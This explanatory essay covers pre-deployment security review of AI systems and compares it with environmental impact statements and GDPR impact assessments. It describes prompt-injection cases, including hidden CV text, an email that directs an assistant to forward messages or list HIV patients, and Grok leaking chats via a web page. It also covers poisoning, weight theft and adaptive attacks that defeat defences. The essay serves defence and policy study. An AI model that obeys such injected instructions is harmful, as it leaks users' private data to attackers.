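# Security by Design and Pre-Deployment Cybersecurity Review for AI Systems

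## What is reviewed when an AI system is reviewed for security

A security review of an AI system examines how people could attack the system, what it could leak, and what damage someone could do with it. A pre-deployment review takes place before the developer releases the system or a customer puts it to use. The developer, an outside assessor, or a government may carry it out. Security by design requires the maker to build protection against attack into the product from the first design decisions, and to stay responsible for the result. Review and security by design belong together because a review at the end can only find flaws the designers left in, and by then changing the design is expensive. The British and American cyber security agencies, NCSC and CISA, made that argument in their 2023 *Guidelines for secure AI system development*.

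A reviewer may examine a model or a system, and the choice affects the result. The model is the trained network, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has adjusted until the network produces useful output. The system is the whole product around the model, including its data, tools, permissions and interface. In September 2026 the American developer Anthropic released a single set of weights as two products, described in a *System Card* (2026), the report on testing that developers publish with a new model. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted customers, has looser ones. By testing the weights alone, a reviewer can learn what both products could do, but little about what a member of the public could get Fable to do.

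An AI system passes through seven stages, and a reviewer can step in at any of them. In design, the developer decides what the system is for, whether AI suits the task, and which tools and data the system may access. In data collection, the developer of a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, gathers text from the public web, private datasets and material that other models generated. In training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, first using this data and then using examples of the desired behaviour, and saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Testing includes red teaming, in which people or machines attack the system as an adversary would.

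A developer can release an AI system through a website, through a paid API for other companies' software, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which cannot be undone. Later updates may retrain the model, change its standing instructions or add a tool. NCSC and CISA advise developers to treat a major update like a new version, since changes to data, model or prompts can change the system's behaviour. At retirement, the developer switches the system off and must decide what to do with the weights, logs and data.

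Some developers now start reviewing well before release because they use their strongest models in-house first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests the model had to pass before staff could use it, in addition to the tests before sale. OpenAI also paused a large training run and restarted it on August 28, 2026, under new safety and security requirements.

### Three questions under one name

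"Cybersecurity review" can cover any of three questions, which need different tests. The robustness question is whether someone can attack the system and turn it against its owner or user. The privacy question is whether the system exposes personal data. The offence question is whether the system can be used to attack others. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and its foreign partners left the offence question out of their risk analysis, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), because others had already covered it. The United States government made it central to Executive Order 14409 in 2026, which has a special category for models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.

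A system can pass on one of these and fail on another. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that passes each CV to a language model to score. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The tool has failed on robustness, but it has leaked nobody's data and would be of no use to a hacker.

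Privacy can fail without anyone tricking a model. Between July and November 2026, researchers at Dragos, a security company, sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. They planted unique web addresses and decoy login details in the prompts and watched for anyone using them. Outsiders visited the addresses and tried the logins, according to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*. Dragos traced the leaks to break-ins at providers, middlemen who looked at customers' prompts without permission, and poor data handling. These faults lie with the companies around the models, so even a perfectly robust model would not have prevented them. A model can also be at fault with no attacker present. In deliberately difficult simulations of office work, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sent data where it should not have gone in 4.3% of cases.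 The rate was 4.5% when OpenAI told the model to ask for the user's approval before consequential steps.

A model that resists attacks well can also be good at carrying them out. GPT-6 Astra resists hidden instructions better than any earlier OpenAI model, and it is the first the company rates "Critical" for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic likewise reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are its strongest release at hacking and its most robust on an outside benchmark. What counts as failing a review on offence is unsettled. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, found no widely accepted criteria for assessing the offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI. The report also describes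 a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices with weak passwords.

A robustness failure often becomes a privacy failure. *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (SC Media, August 2026) describes how a researcher got xAI's assistant, Grok, to send users' chats to an outsider. The user only had to ask Grok to summarize a malicious web page.

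### Weaknesses that ordinary software lacks

An AI system inherits the flaws of the servers and code libraries it runs on. The model adds its own weaknesses, and four matter most here.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. It works because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the material for the task, such as the contents of an inbox, as one sequence, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which parts are instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text telling an assistant to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant processes the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker does not need to target anyone in particular and can send the same email to a thousand people.

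The US standards institute NIST also calls this agent hijacking when the target is an agent, a system that takes actions with tools. Companies have tried it as well as criminals. The Hacker News reported in *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) that Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese hosting company, had been sending prompts to visiting AI agents to try to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company described this as an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop.

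Data poisoning happens earlier, during data collection or training. An attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model behaves differently, either in general or only when given an input the attacker has prepared. The second kind is harder for a reviewer to detect, since the model may look normal on every test that lacks the prepared input. ANSSI judges that poisoning takes considerable effort, because developers' practices tend to make models more resilient, but considers it particularly dangerous where a model is used to sort medical images or protect physical safety. Agents that keep notes between tasks can be poisoned with less effort and without any training. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covered four attacks by four research teams in ten days, including one that used a poisoned memory.

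A neural network can memorise parts of its training data, and an attacker who queries it skilfully or has its weights may be able to extract them. If the training data included medical letters or private messages, the model itself may therefore contain personal data.

Stealing a model's weights means copying the file that contains them. The thief gets the product of the whole training run and can use it without the developer's filters and monitoring, so a stolen copy of Fable 5.1 would lack the safeguards that distinguish it from Mythos 5.1. Someone without access to the file may still imitate the model's functions by sending it enough queries. To guard against direct theft, OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra and restricts who can open them.

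### Why there is often no patch

Engineers fix a security flaw in an ordinary program by rewriting the faulty code. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, because a language model has no separate channel for commands. Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, or label text that comes from outside sources. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but don't remove the underlying cause.

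A trained model's behaviour comes from all its weights together, and ANSSI warns that this opacity makes it hard to trace errors to their cause. The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs, so a single successful test is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary code. This leaves developers with retraining, filters, and limits on what the system may do. In December 2025, OpenAI gave its browser agent Atlas a newly trained model and stronger safeguards, but expected prompt injection to remain a threat, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

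Retraining can also go wrong. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported in November on research in which agents trained on more injection attacks were easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. In the Grok case, the company received the researcher's warning in June, and the assistant was still leaking in August.

David C advises developers to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person, and to limit the damage with ordinary code. An assistant processing a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may not be suitable for the job.

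### How well the defences hold

Published defences have done badly against attackers who know about them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence, through automated search, machine learning and a contest among more than 500 people, broke most of them at rates above 90%. Two defences that had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of known attacks each let through more than 95% of the adapted ones.

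Models differ in how well they resist indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. The organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, because contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and real attackers usually cannot.

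An attack that rarely works can still succeed because the attacker can try again. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and the setting matters as much as the number of attempts. In February 2026, VentureBeat compared two settings using Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

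Results on known attacks have since improved considerably. On a benchmark that the testing company Gray Swan built from its competitions, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 27.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, and 1.0% against Claude Fable 5.1. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues warned about, and Anthropic published a harsher test alongside it. In that test, an automated attacker trained on the same scenarios succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks. Extra filters that inspect incoming text cut this to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. These results show how much a score depends on the attacker, although Anthropic regards the test conditions as far more generous to the attacker than real ones, which seems right.

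To keep Fable 5.1 from helping hackers, Anthropic's system passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the same test, without the extra filters, every successful attack came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. The comparison is imperfect because the requests that stayed with Fable 5.1 may have been milder. Even so, a safeguard against helping hackers seems to have made the product less robust to attack, and a reviewer who tested only Fable 5.1 would have missed this.

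In June 2026, after 6,000 prompt injection attempts against one AI assistant had failed, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) acknowledged that training had made such attacks much harder. He still advised against using these systems anywhere an injection could do irreversible damage.

### Four strengths of review

Reviews also differ in who conducts them and who can stop a release. In a self-assessment, the developer tests its own product and decides what to do about the results. Most of the tests in Anthropic's card are self-assessments. The developer also chooses which results to publish. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave prompt injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI and Meta for one each, and Google for none.

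In an outside assessment, such as Gray Swan's benchmark, someone other than the developer runs the tests. These assessments vary in how independent they are. AI developers helped sponsor the competition behind Gray Swan's benchmark, and some of their employees co-wrote the resulting paper with staff of the British and American government testing institutes. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking filters on, which limits what they can learn about the model without them. Outside testers also make mistakes. Gray Swan found that it had run some earlier tests of Claude models with the wrong settings, and corrected them.

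Under a notification requirement, the developer must tell a government about a model before release, perhaps with test results. Officials gain information and some time to prepare. They can object, but the requirement does not in itself let them block the release. Under an approval requirement, release is unlawful until an authority agrees, as with new medicines.

The order runs from the least power over the developer to the most, and it does not show how thorough the tests are. An authority could approve a model based on a fixed benchmark and a 1.0% score. The attacker that succeeded more than half the time came from Gray Swan, a private company that cannot forbid a release.

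## Environmental impact statements and data protection assessments, 1970 to 2018

The main models for reviewing AI before release come from American environmental law and European data protection law. Both require an organisation to write down what harm an action might cause before taking it. A federal agency that wants to approve a ski resort has to study the resort's effects on the valley, and a company that wants to process personal data in a risky way has to study the possible effects on the people concerned. The environmental study is public and opponents can challenge it in court, but the data protection study usually stays in the company's files. A regulator can still forbid the processing.

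### The steps of an environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) became law on January 1, 1970. It was the first federal statute to use impact statements, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist, had told a Senate hearing in April 1969 that the bill needed an "action-forcing" mechanism. The House version had none, but the negotiators kept the Senate's text, which required impact statements.

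NEPA binds federal agencies, but it also affects private companies when they need a federal permit and sometimes when they take federal money. Under the U.S. Code, an agency must write an environmental impact statement if its action would have a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect" on the environment. It can skip the statement if the action is of a kind that normally does no significant harm, or if the law leaves the agency no choice about whether to act.

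When the effect is unlikely to be significant, or is unknown, the agency writes an environmental assessment. This short public document ends either in a finding of no significant impact, which closes the matter, or in a decision to write the full statement. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) counts more than 100,000 federal actions a year that are subject to the law. About 99% of the analyses take a shorter form than the full statement, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. The Council found 1,903 full statements over those fifteen years, or about 127 a year.

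The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) describes in detail how the full procedure worked in one case. In 1978 a company applied to the Forest Service for a permit to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. Issuing the permit would be a major federal action, so the Forest Service needed an impact statement.

An agency begins by publishing a notice of intent, which must now ask the public for comments on alternatives, impacts and relevant studies. The agency then decides which effects and alternatives to examine, a step called scoping, and drafts the environmental impact statement. The U.S. Code requires the statement to cover the foreseeable effects, the harm the agency could not avoid if it went ahead, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing. It must also identify any resources the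 project would use up permanently.

For Sandy Butte, the Forest Service compared five options, from no resort to a 16-lift ski area for 10,500 skiers. The impact statement predicted that even if the Forest Service refused the permit, private building in the valley would produce enough wood smoke to harm air quality in certain weather, and that each larger resort would make this worse. Including the no-resort option let readers distinguish the smoke the resort would add from the smoke expected without it.

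The Forest Service circulated its draft in 1982. Washington's Department of Game replied that the resort could reduce the valley's herd of some 30,000 mule deer by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated a loss of about 15%. The Council's regulations at the time required an agency to seek comments on the draft and to discuss serious opposing views in the final statement, so the 1984 final statement included the state's estimate as well.

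The regulations required an agency to wait at least 30 days after the final statement before issuing its record of decision. The regional forester chose the second-largest option, with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers, and told his staff to find and carry out measures to reduce the harm.

In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council*, a 1989 case about a dam, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency must supplement its final environmental impact statement if it still has a major action to take and new information points to significant effects that it has not considered. The agency itself decides whether a supplement is needed, and the Court accepted the Army Corps of Engineers' view that the dam did not need one.

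Opponents can also sue. NEPA doesn't mention lawsuits, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that judges could check whether agencies had complied. Judges do this under a general law on agency decisions, and opponents normally have six years to bring a claim. A judge who finds a decision arbitrary usually cancels it and sends it back to the agency.

### A duty to study harm

Four organisations sued over Sandy Butte, and an appeals court agreed that the statement was inadequate. The court held that the Forest Service had to develop measures to protect the air before granting the permit, and that it had to analyse the worst case if it could not get enough information about the deer.

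The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on both points. An agency must discuss how it could reduce the harm, because otherwise nobody can judge how serious the harm is, but it does not have to adopt any of those measures. NEPA would have allowed the Forest Service to issue the permit even if it expected to lose every deer in the herd, as long as it had studied the loss first. The Court wrote that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". A ban on the harm itself has to come from another statute, such as the Endangered Species Act.

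The Council had already dropped the worst-case requirement from its regulations. Agencies that lacked information instead had to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the likely harm using generally accepted methods. The Court approved of the change because the older rule could distort decisions by overemphasising highly speculative harms. Reviewers of AI face the same choice when they have little evidence about a potentially severe danger.

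The ruling cleared the way for the permit, but the project stalled for financial and logistical reasons, and its backers gave it up in 1995, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history.

### Four and a half years and 661 pages

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) covers 1,276 statements. The average time from notice of intent to final decision was 4.5 years, and the median was 3.5. A few very long reviews, including two that took 21 and 25 years, pull up the average. Highway projects averaged more than seven years. Agencies spent 58% of the time getting to a draft and another 32% turning the draft into a final statement, which includes answering comments. In a separate count, also from 2020, the Council found that final statements averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447.

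In 2023 Congress limited environmental impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, and gave agencies two years to finish them. The page limits exclude citations and appendices, and an agency can extend the deadline if it needs more time. The same amendments let a company write the statement for its own project under the agency's supervision, but the agency must evaluate it independently and take responsibility for it. They also excuse agencies from doing new research unless it is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and duration are reasonable.

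The median time from notice of intent to final statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, when 41% of statements took two years or less. Most of the drop came before Congress set the deadline, since the median was already 2.5 years in 2021.

Critics blame the law for delays and paperwork. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, reports that the average length of impact statements rose from 2013 to 2017, and thinks that preparing them probably significantly affected how long approvals took. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), some judges examined statements too aggressively, so agencies that feared lawsuits took more time and wrote longer ones. The opinion adds that opponents learned to use the law to slow projects, including wind and solar farms, and that some projects never started.

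The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends regulation, replies that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay over the whole life of a project. The Council's figures can't settle this, because they include time when an applicant has paused work or lost funding. They do give the Center's view some support. The median gap between the final statement and the decision was 2.8 months, though agencies had to wait only 30 days, which suggests that something other than the environmental study was delaying decisions.

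It is harder to tell whether the statements led to better decisions. The Court reasoned in *Robertson* that an agency finds out about harm before it has committed money, and that outsiders can correct its mistakes. Something like this happened at Sandy Butte, where the state challenged the figure for the deer and local governments learned that they would need to control wood smoke. But the Forest Service still approved the second-largest resort, and nobody can know what it would have done without the study. Delay is easier to measure because every review has a start date and an end date, but it is not necessarily the larger effect.

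### How the courts gave the study force, and what changed in 2025

NEPA itself gives no power to stop a project, but agencies often lost lawsuits over missing or inadequate statements, even after 45 years of experience, and judges then halted the project until the agency complied. This power came from the lower courts. The Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge, according to the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which argues that the lower courts had turned a procedural law into one that often ended projects.

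*Seven County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal railway board held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and wrote a statement of over 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the railway's approval anyway, because the board had not fully analysed the extra drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2025. It held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even if they are foreseeable, and that judges should accept an agency's reasonable choices about what to include. A flawed statement is no longer grounds for cancelling an approval unless there is reason to think a better one might have changed the agency's decision. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* reports that at least five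 federal appeals courts have since deferred to agencies in the same way. Environmental groups have still won some lower-court cases in which the Forest Service had approved logging without identifying where it would take place.

The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the central regulations at about the same time. It had issued them in 1978, relying on an order from President Carter that made them binding on other agencies. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Council had no authority to issue binding rules (Venable, *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations*, 2026), and in January 2025 President Trump revoked Carter's order. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew the regulations effective April 11, 2025, and a rule of the same title (2026) made the withdrawal final in January 2026.

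Each agency now follows its own procedures, with non-binding guidance from the Council. *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*, from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, describes that guidance. The public may notice the difference at the draft stage. The statute tells agencies to ask for public comments in the notice of intent, but the government-wide duty to seek comments on a draft and answer them came from the regulations. At Sandy Butte, the state used the draft stage to object to the figure for the deer.

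Congress may further limit lawsuits over environmental reviews. In December 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would cut the deadline for suing from six years to 150 days. Judges could still send an approval back for more work but could no longer cancel it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* (2026).

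### From privacy impact assessments to the GDPR

Privacy officials borrowed the idea of an impact assessment in the 1990s, first in countries such as Canada, New Zealand and Australia. In the United States, the E-Government Act of 2002 required federal agencies to assess privacy before buying or building systems that handle information about identifiable people, and to publish the result where practicable. European law at first relied instead on the Data Protection Directive of 1995, under which organisations notified regulators of their data processing and regulators were supposed to check the riskiest kinds in advance.

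The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, dropped the general duty to notify regulators of data processing and required organisations to assess risky processing themselves. Edwards and Veale (2018) explain the reasoning in *Enslaving the Algorithm*. A regulator cannot control everything from above, so the organisations that process data have to help design safer systems. The law also cannot rely on individuals to enforce their rights, because few people ever ask to see the data held on them and an explanation of an unfair decision often arrives too late to help.

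Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if it uses new technology. It names three cases:

- automated evaluation of people, such as credit scoring, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records, or of criminal records
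- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address them. A hospital that wants a language model to summarise patients' letters would have to say which letters the model receives and why, and whether the model needs the patients' names. It would also have to consider how one patient's details could end up in another's summary, and what would prevent that. The hospital must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. It should seek patients' views where appropriate, and review the assessment when the risk changes.

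Under Article 36, if a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts processing. The regulator has eight weeks to respond, or fourteen in complex cases. If it thinks the processing would break the law, it gives written advice and can use its other powers, including a ban. In the terms used earlier, this is a notification requirement under which the regulator can exercise a veto. Its weak point is that the organisation decides whether the remaining risk is high, so an organisation that judges its own measures sufficient doesn't have to consult the regulator.

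Unlike NEPA, the GDPR also doesn't require a comparison of alternatives, although an assessment of necessity may lead to one. It doesn't require publication either, so there is no European equivalent of the Council's 1,903 statements. Much of what outsiders know about these assessments comes from disputes, which likely makes the assessments seem to fail more often than they do.

Three British cases show how these assessments can go wrong. In July 2020 the government conceded that it had launched its programme for tracing coronavirus contacts without the required assessment. A month later the Court of Appeal in London ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition. The police had written an assessment, but they wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy, so they did not deal properly with the risks. In October 2023, when Snap's chatbot My AI was already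 in use, the British regulator provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed its risks, particularly to children. The regulator closed the case in May 2024, after Snap had written a more thorough assessment.

### Applying the assessment to AI models

If a trained AI model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to storing and sharing the model as well as to training it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed whether trained models contain personal data in its Opinion 28/2024. It issued the opinion in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request.

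The Board said that regulators could not assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and had to decide case by case. A developer that claims anonymity must show that anyone is very unlikely to extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, and that users are very unlikely to obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Both judgments must take into account all the means that someone could reasonably be expected to use. As evidence, the Board pointed regulators to the developer's documentation, including any impact assessment, and to tests of how well the model resists known attacks for recovering training data. A privacy assessment of a language model may therefore need the results of security testing.

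The opinion also covers unlawfully trained models. A regulator can impose a fine, restrict the processing, or order the developer to delete the training data or even the model. A company that deploys someone else's model should make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is anonymous, however, unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful under the GDPR.

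Ireland's data protection regulator supervises many of the large American technology companies in Europe and has dealt with several AI models. In September 2024, more than a year after Google announced its model PaLM 2, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether Google had been required to carry out an impact assessment before using Europeans' data to develop the model, and whether it had done so.

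The regulator intervened earlier with Meta, which planned to train its models on public posts by adult users in Europe. Meta paused the plan in June 2024 at the regulator's request and went ahead in May 2025, after giving users clearer notices and an easier way to object, and updating its impact assessment. The regulator did not formally approve the training, and asked Meta to report on how the measures were working. The episode shows that this kind of review can delay an AI project by almost a year before processing begins. But Meta agreed to wait, and the result might have been different with a less cooperative company.

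A data protection assessment covers only part of what a security review of AI would need to cover. The GDPR applies only to personal data, but Edwards and Veale point out that a self-driving car that uses only traffic and road data could still kill someone. Similarly, a model that can break into company networks may need no personal data to do so, and Article 35 gives nobody a reason to test for that ability. The EU's AI Act has since added a fundamental rights impact assessment for some users of high-risk AI systems.

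In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. National regulators now keep their own lists of processing that requires an assessment. The proposal would replace these with EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not require one, and add a common template and method. It would also confirm that developers can rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for training AI on personal data, subject to safeguards. Finally, it would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. That organisation would then have no duty under Article 35 to assess the data.

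## Proposals to give AI an equivalent of environmental review, 2015 to 2026

The GDPR makes organisations study the risks of processing personal data, but they do not have to publish the study, and the public has no formal chance to comment. Even before the GDPR took effect, American legal scholars began proposing a more public review modelled on the environmental impact statement, first for surveillance technology and later for algorithms. They wanted this because hardly anyone outside the companies and agencies involved knew what these systems did to people.

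### Surveillance as pollution

*Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (Froomkin, 2015) argued that mass surveillance is like pollution from a factory, which saves the factory money but harms people downstream. The police force or company that installs the sensors benefits, while the people it records lose privacy, often without knowing. Froomkin proposed that anyone planning a large project with a significant effect on privacy should first publish a Privacy Impact Notice.

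Federal agencies already had to write privacy impact assessments, but nobody could force an agency to correct a bad one. Under Froomkin's proposal, people could sue over incomplete disclosure in a notice, and a successful lawsuit could delay the project, as under NEPA. In its broadest form, the notice requirement would also cover private companies and state and local governments.

Froomkin also wanted to fix NEPA's weak follow-up. Some developers avoid a full environmental impact statement by promising to reduce the harm. This may be the law's greatest success, because developers who fear a long review have a reason to design less damaging projects. But too little checking is done afterwards to show how often developers kept their promises or whether the measures worked. Froomkin therefore wanted reports at least once a year after launch and an expiry date on each notice.

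Froomkin expected few people to read the notices, but he thought journalists and privacy organisations would read them and alert everyone else. In Seattle, the police used a $2.6 million federal grant to install a wireless network downtown, with 160 access points on poles. The network could track every phone and other Wi-Fi device within range, and the police switched it on without consulting the public. A notice would have disclosed the tracking ability before the equipment was installed.

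### From police software to private companies

*Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (Selbst, 2017) applied the idea to software that predicts where crime will happen or who will be involved. Police departments were buying these products without investigating whether they worked or discriminated. Selbst wanted a department to write an "algorithmic impact statement" before buying. The statement would explain the main design choices and report how well each version of the software worked and how differently it affected racial groups. The department would not have to explain why the differences arose, since that may be impossible to find out.

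Selbst kept five of the six requirements in the federal rule on the contents of environmental statements. He dropped the one on options outside an agency's own powers because it made little sense for police. He considered the option of doing nothing especially important. A department that has already paid for software will ask how to use it and forget to ask whether it should, so the study has to come before the purchase. The public would comment on the scope of the study and again on the draft. Selbst also wanted judges to be able to review the department's final choice, which NEPA doesn't allow. Judges would still have to leave the police some room for judgment, because people disagree about what makes an algorithm fair.

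Cost is an obvious objection, since the most common type of American police department has ten or fewer officers. Selbst replied that some of the cost is useful, because a department that has to spend time justifying new software may conclude that it doesn't need it. Departments had taken surplus military equipment because it was cheap or free, and violent confrontations increased as a result.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, extended the idea to all public agencies. Under the framework in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), an agency would publish its definition of an "automated decision system" and list the systems it has or plans to get. It would assess each one for errors, bias and harm, and plan how outside researchers could examine it after launch. The agency would have to disclose all this before making its final decision on a new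 system. The public could comment, and could challenge an inadequate assessment before an oversight body or in court. The agency would renew the assessment regularly, for instance every two years.

A very broad definition of the systems subject to review would make an agency assess its spell-checker, while a very narrow one could leave out the software that assigns children to schools. Reisman and colleagues wanted the review to apply however an agency gets a system, even if it doesn't buy it. For example, the data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

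They also wanted agencies to buy only from companies that gave up any claim to trade secrecy over their test results. This may be the most useful part of the framework for security, because a city or a public hospital can't stop a developer from releasing an insecure product but can refuse to buy it.

Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 law review article that reappeared online in 2026, proposes a "human impact statement" that private companies would adopt voluntarily. Katyal thought government regulation would work better but saw little sign of it coming. Under the proposal, a company would publicly commit to fairness and separate the people who build an algorithm from those responsible for compliance. It would identify the groups the algorithm could affect, study how its errors affect each one, and compare less discriminatory designs. After launch,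 it would keep testing the algorithm and its data.

Under this plan, nobody outside the company could stop a release, and Katyal recognised that a company might write the statement to suit itself. Katyal therefore also relied on employees to report harmful algorithms, and argued that a 2016 federal trade secrets law, which gives whistleblowers some immunity, could protect them.

Canada has put the idea into practice. By 2023, all its federal executive agencies had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment for any proposed AI system, according to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023). Microsoft required its own version for all its AI products. It is less clear how reliably Canadian agencies complied. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) cites a February 2021 newspaper report in which Canada's privacy commissioner said the defence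 department had skirted the federal rules on using AI.

Froomkin was concerned with privacy, and the other authors mainly with discrimination and fair procedure, so none of these proposals is a cybersecurity impact statement. Security came into the discussion through data breaches, which the law professor Dennis Hirsch compared to oil spills. *Data Pollution* (Ben-Shahar, 2018) likewise treated the theft of financial files on 143 million people from Equifax, a credit reporting company, as a harmful "emission" of data. These comparisons cover data leaked or stolen from a company, but not an AI system that an attacker takes over and uses.

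### An invented example: the hospital assistant

The headings of an environmental review can still organise a security review. In this example, which is invented along with its figures, a public hospital wants an AI assistant to read patient records and incoming email and answer routine questions.

The hospital would begin by stating its purpose, which is to answer emails within one day. Its staff receive 600 a day and take three days to answer them. It should describe the need in those terms because defining the purpose as installing an AI assistant would rule out every other solution before the study began.

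It would then compare the alternatives, including doing nothing:

| Option | How it works | What a malicious email could do |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Staff read and answer everything | Deceive a member of staff |
| Sorting only | The assistant reads email but has no access to records | Send messages to the wrong queue and delay an urgent one |
| One record at a time | Staff confirm who the sender is, ordinary software opens only that patient's record, and the assistant drafts a reply for staff to send | Produce a false or harmful draft, or expose details from that one record |
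| Full access | The assistant searches all records and sends replies itself | Send many patients' records to the attacker |

To document the foreseeable harm, the hospital would describe a possible attack. Someone sends an email that appears to be about an appointment, with hidden text telling the assistant to find patients with HIV and include their names in its reply. An assistant with full access to the records may do this and send the reply before anyone looks. The hospital would also report how it tested for this attack, including who played the attackers and how long they had. Suppose its testers spent two weeks adapting their emails, and 30 out of 1,000 attempts extracted another patient's details from the full-access version. None did so from the version limited to one record, because the software never opened a second record.

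The hospital's review would also cover leaks at the company that runs the model and harm that doesn't involve an attacker, such as a reply that leaves out an allergy. It would list confidentiality under NEPA's heading for resources used up permanently, because the hospital can't make a medical record private again once strangers have copied it.

Mitigation would include the one-record limit, a block on links and attachments in replies, and a way to switch the assistant off without stopping the email service. The hospital should also state what risk remains after each measure. For instance, staff who approve hundreds of drafts a day may stop reading them closely. As at Sandy Butte, another law would have to require the measures for them to be binding.

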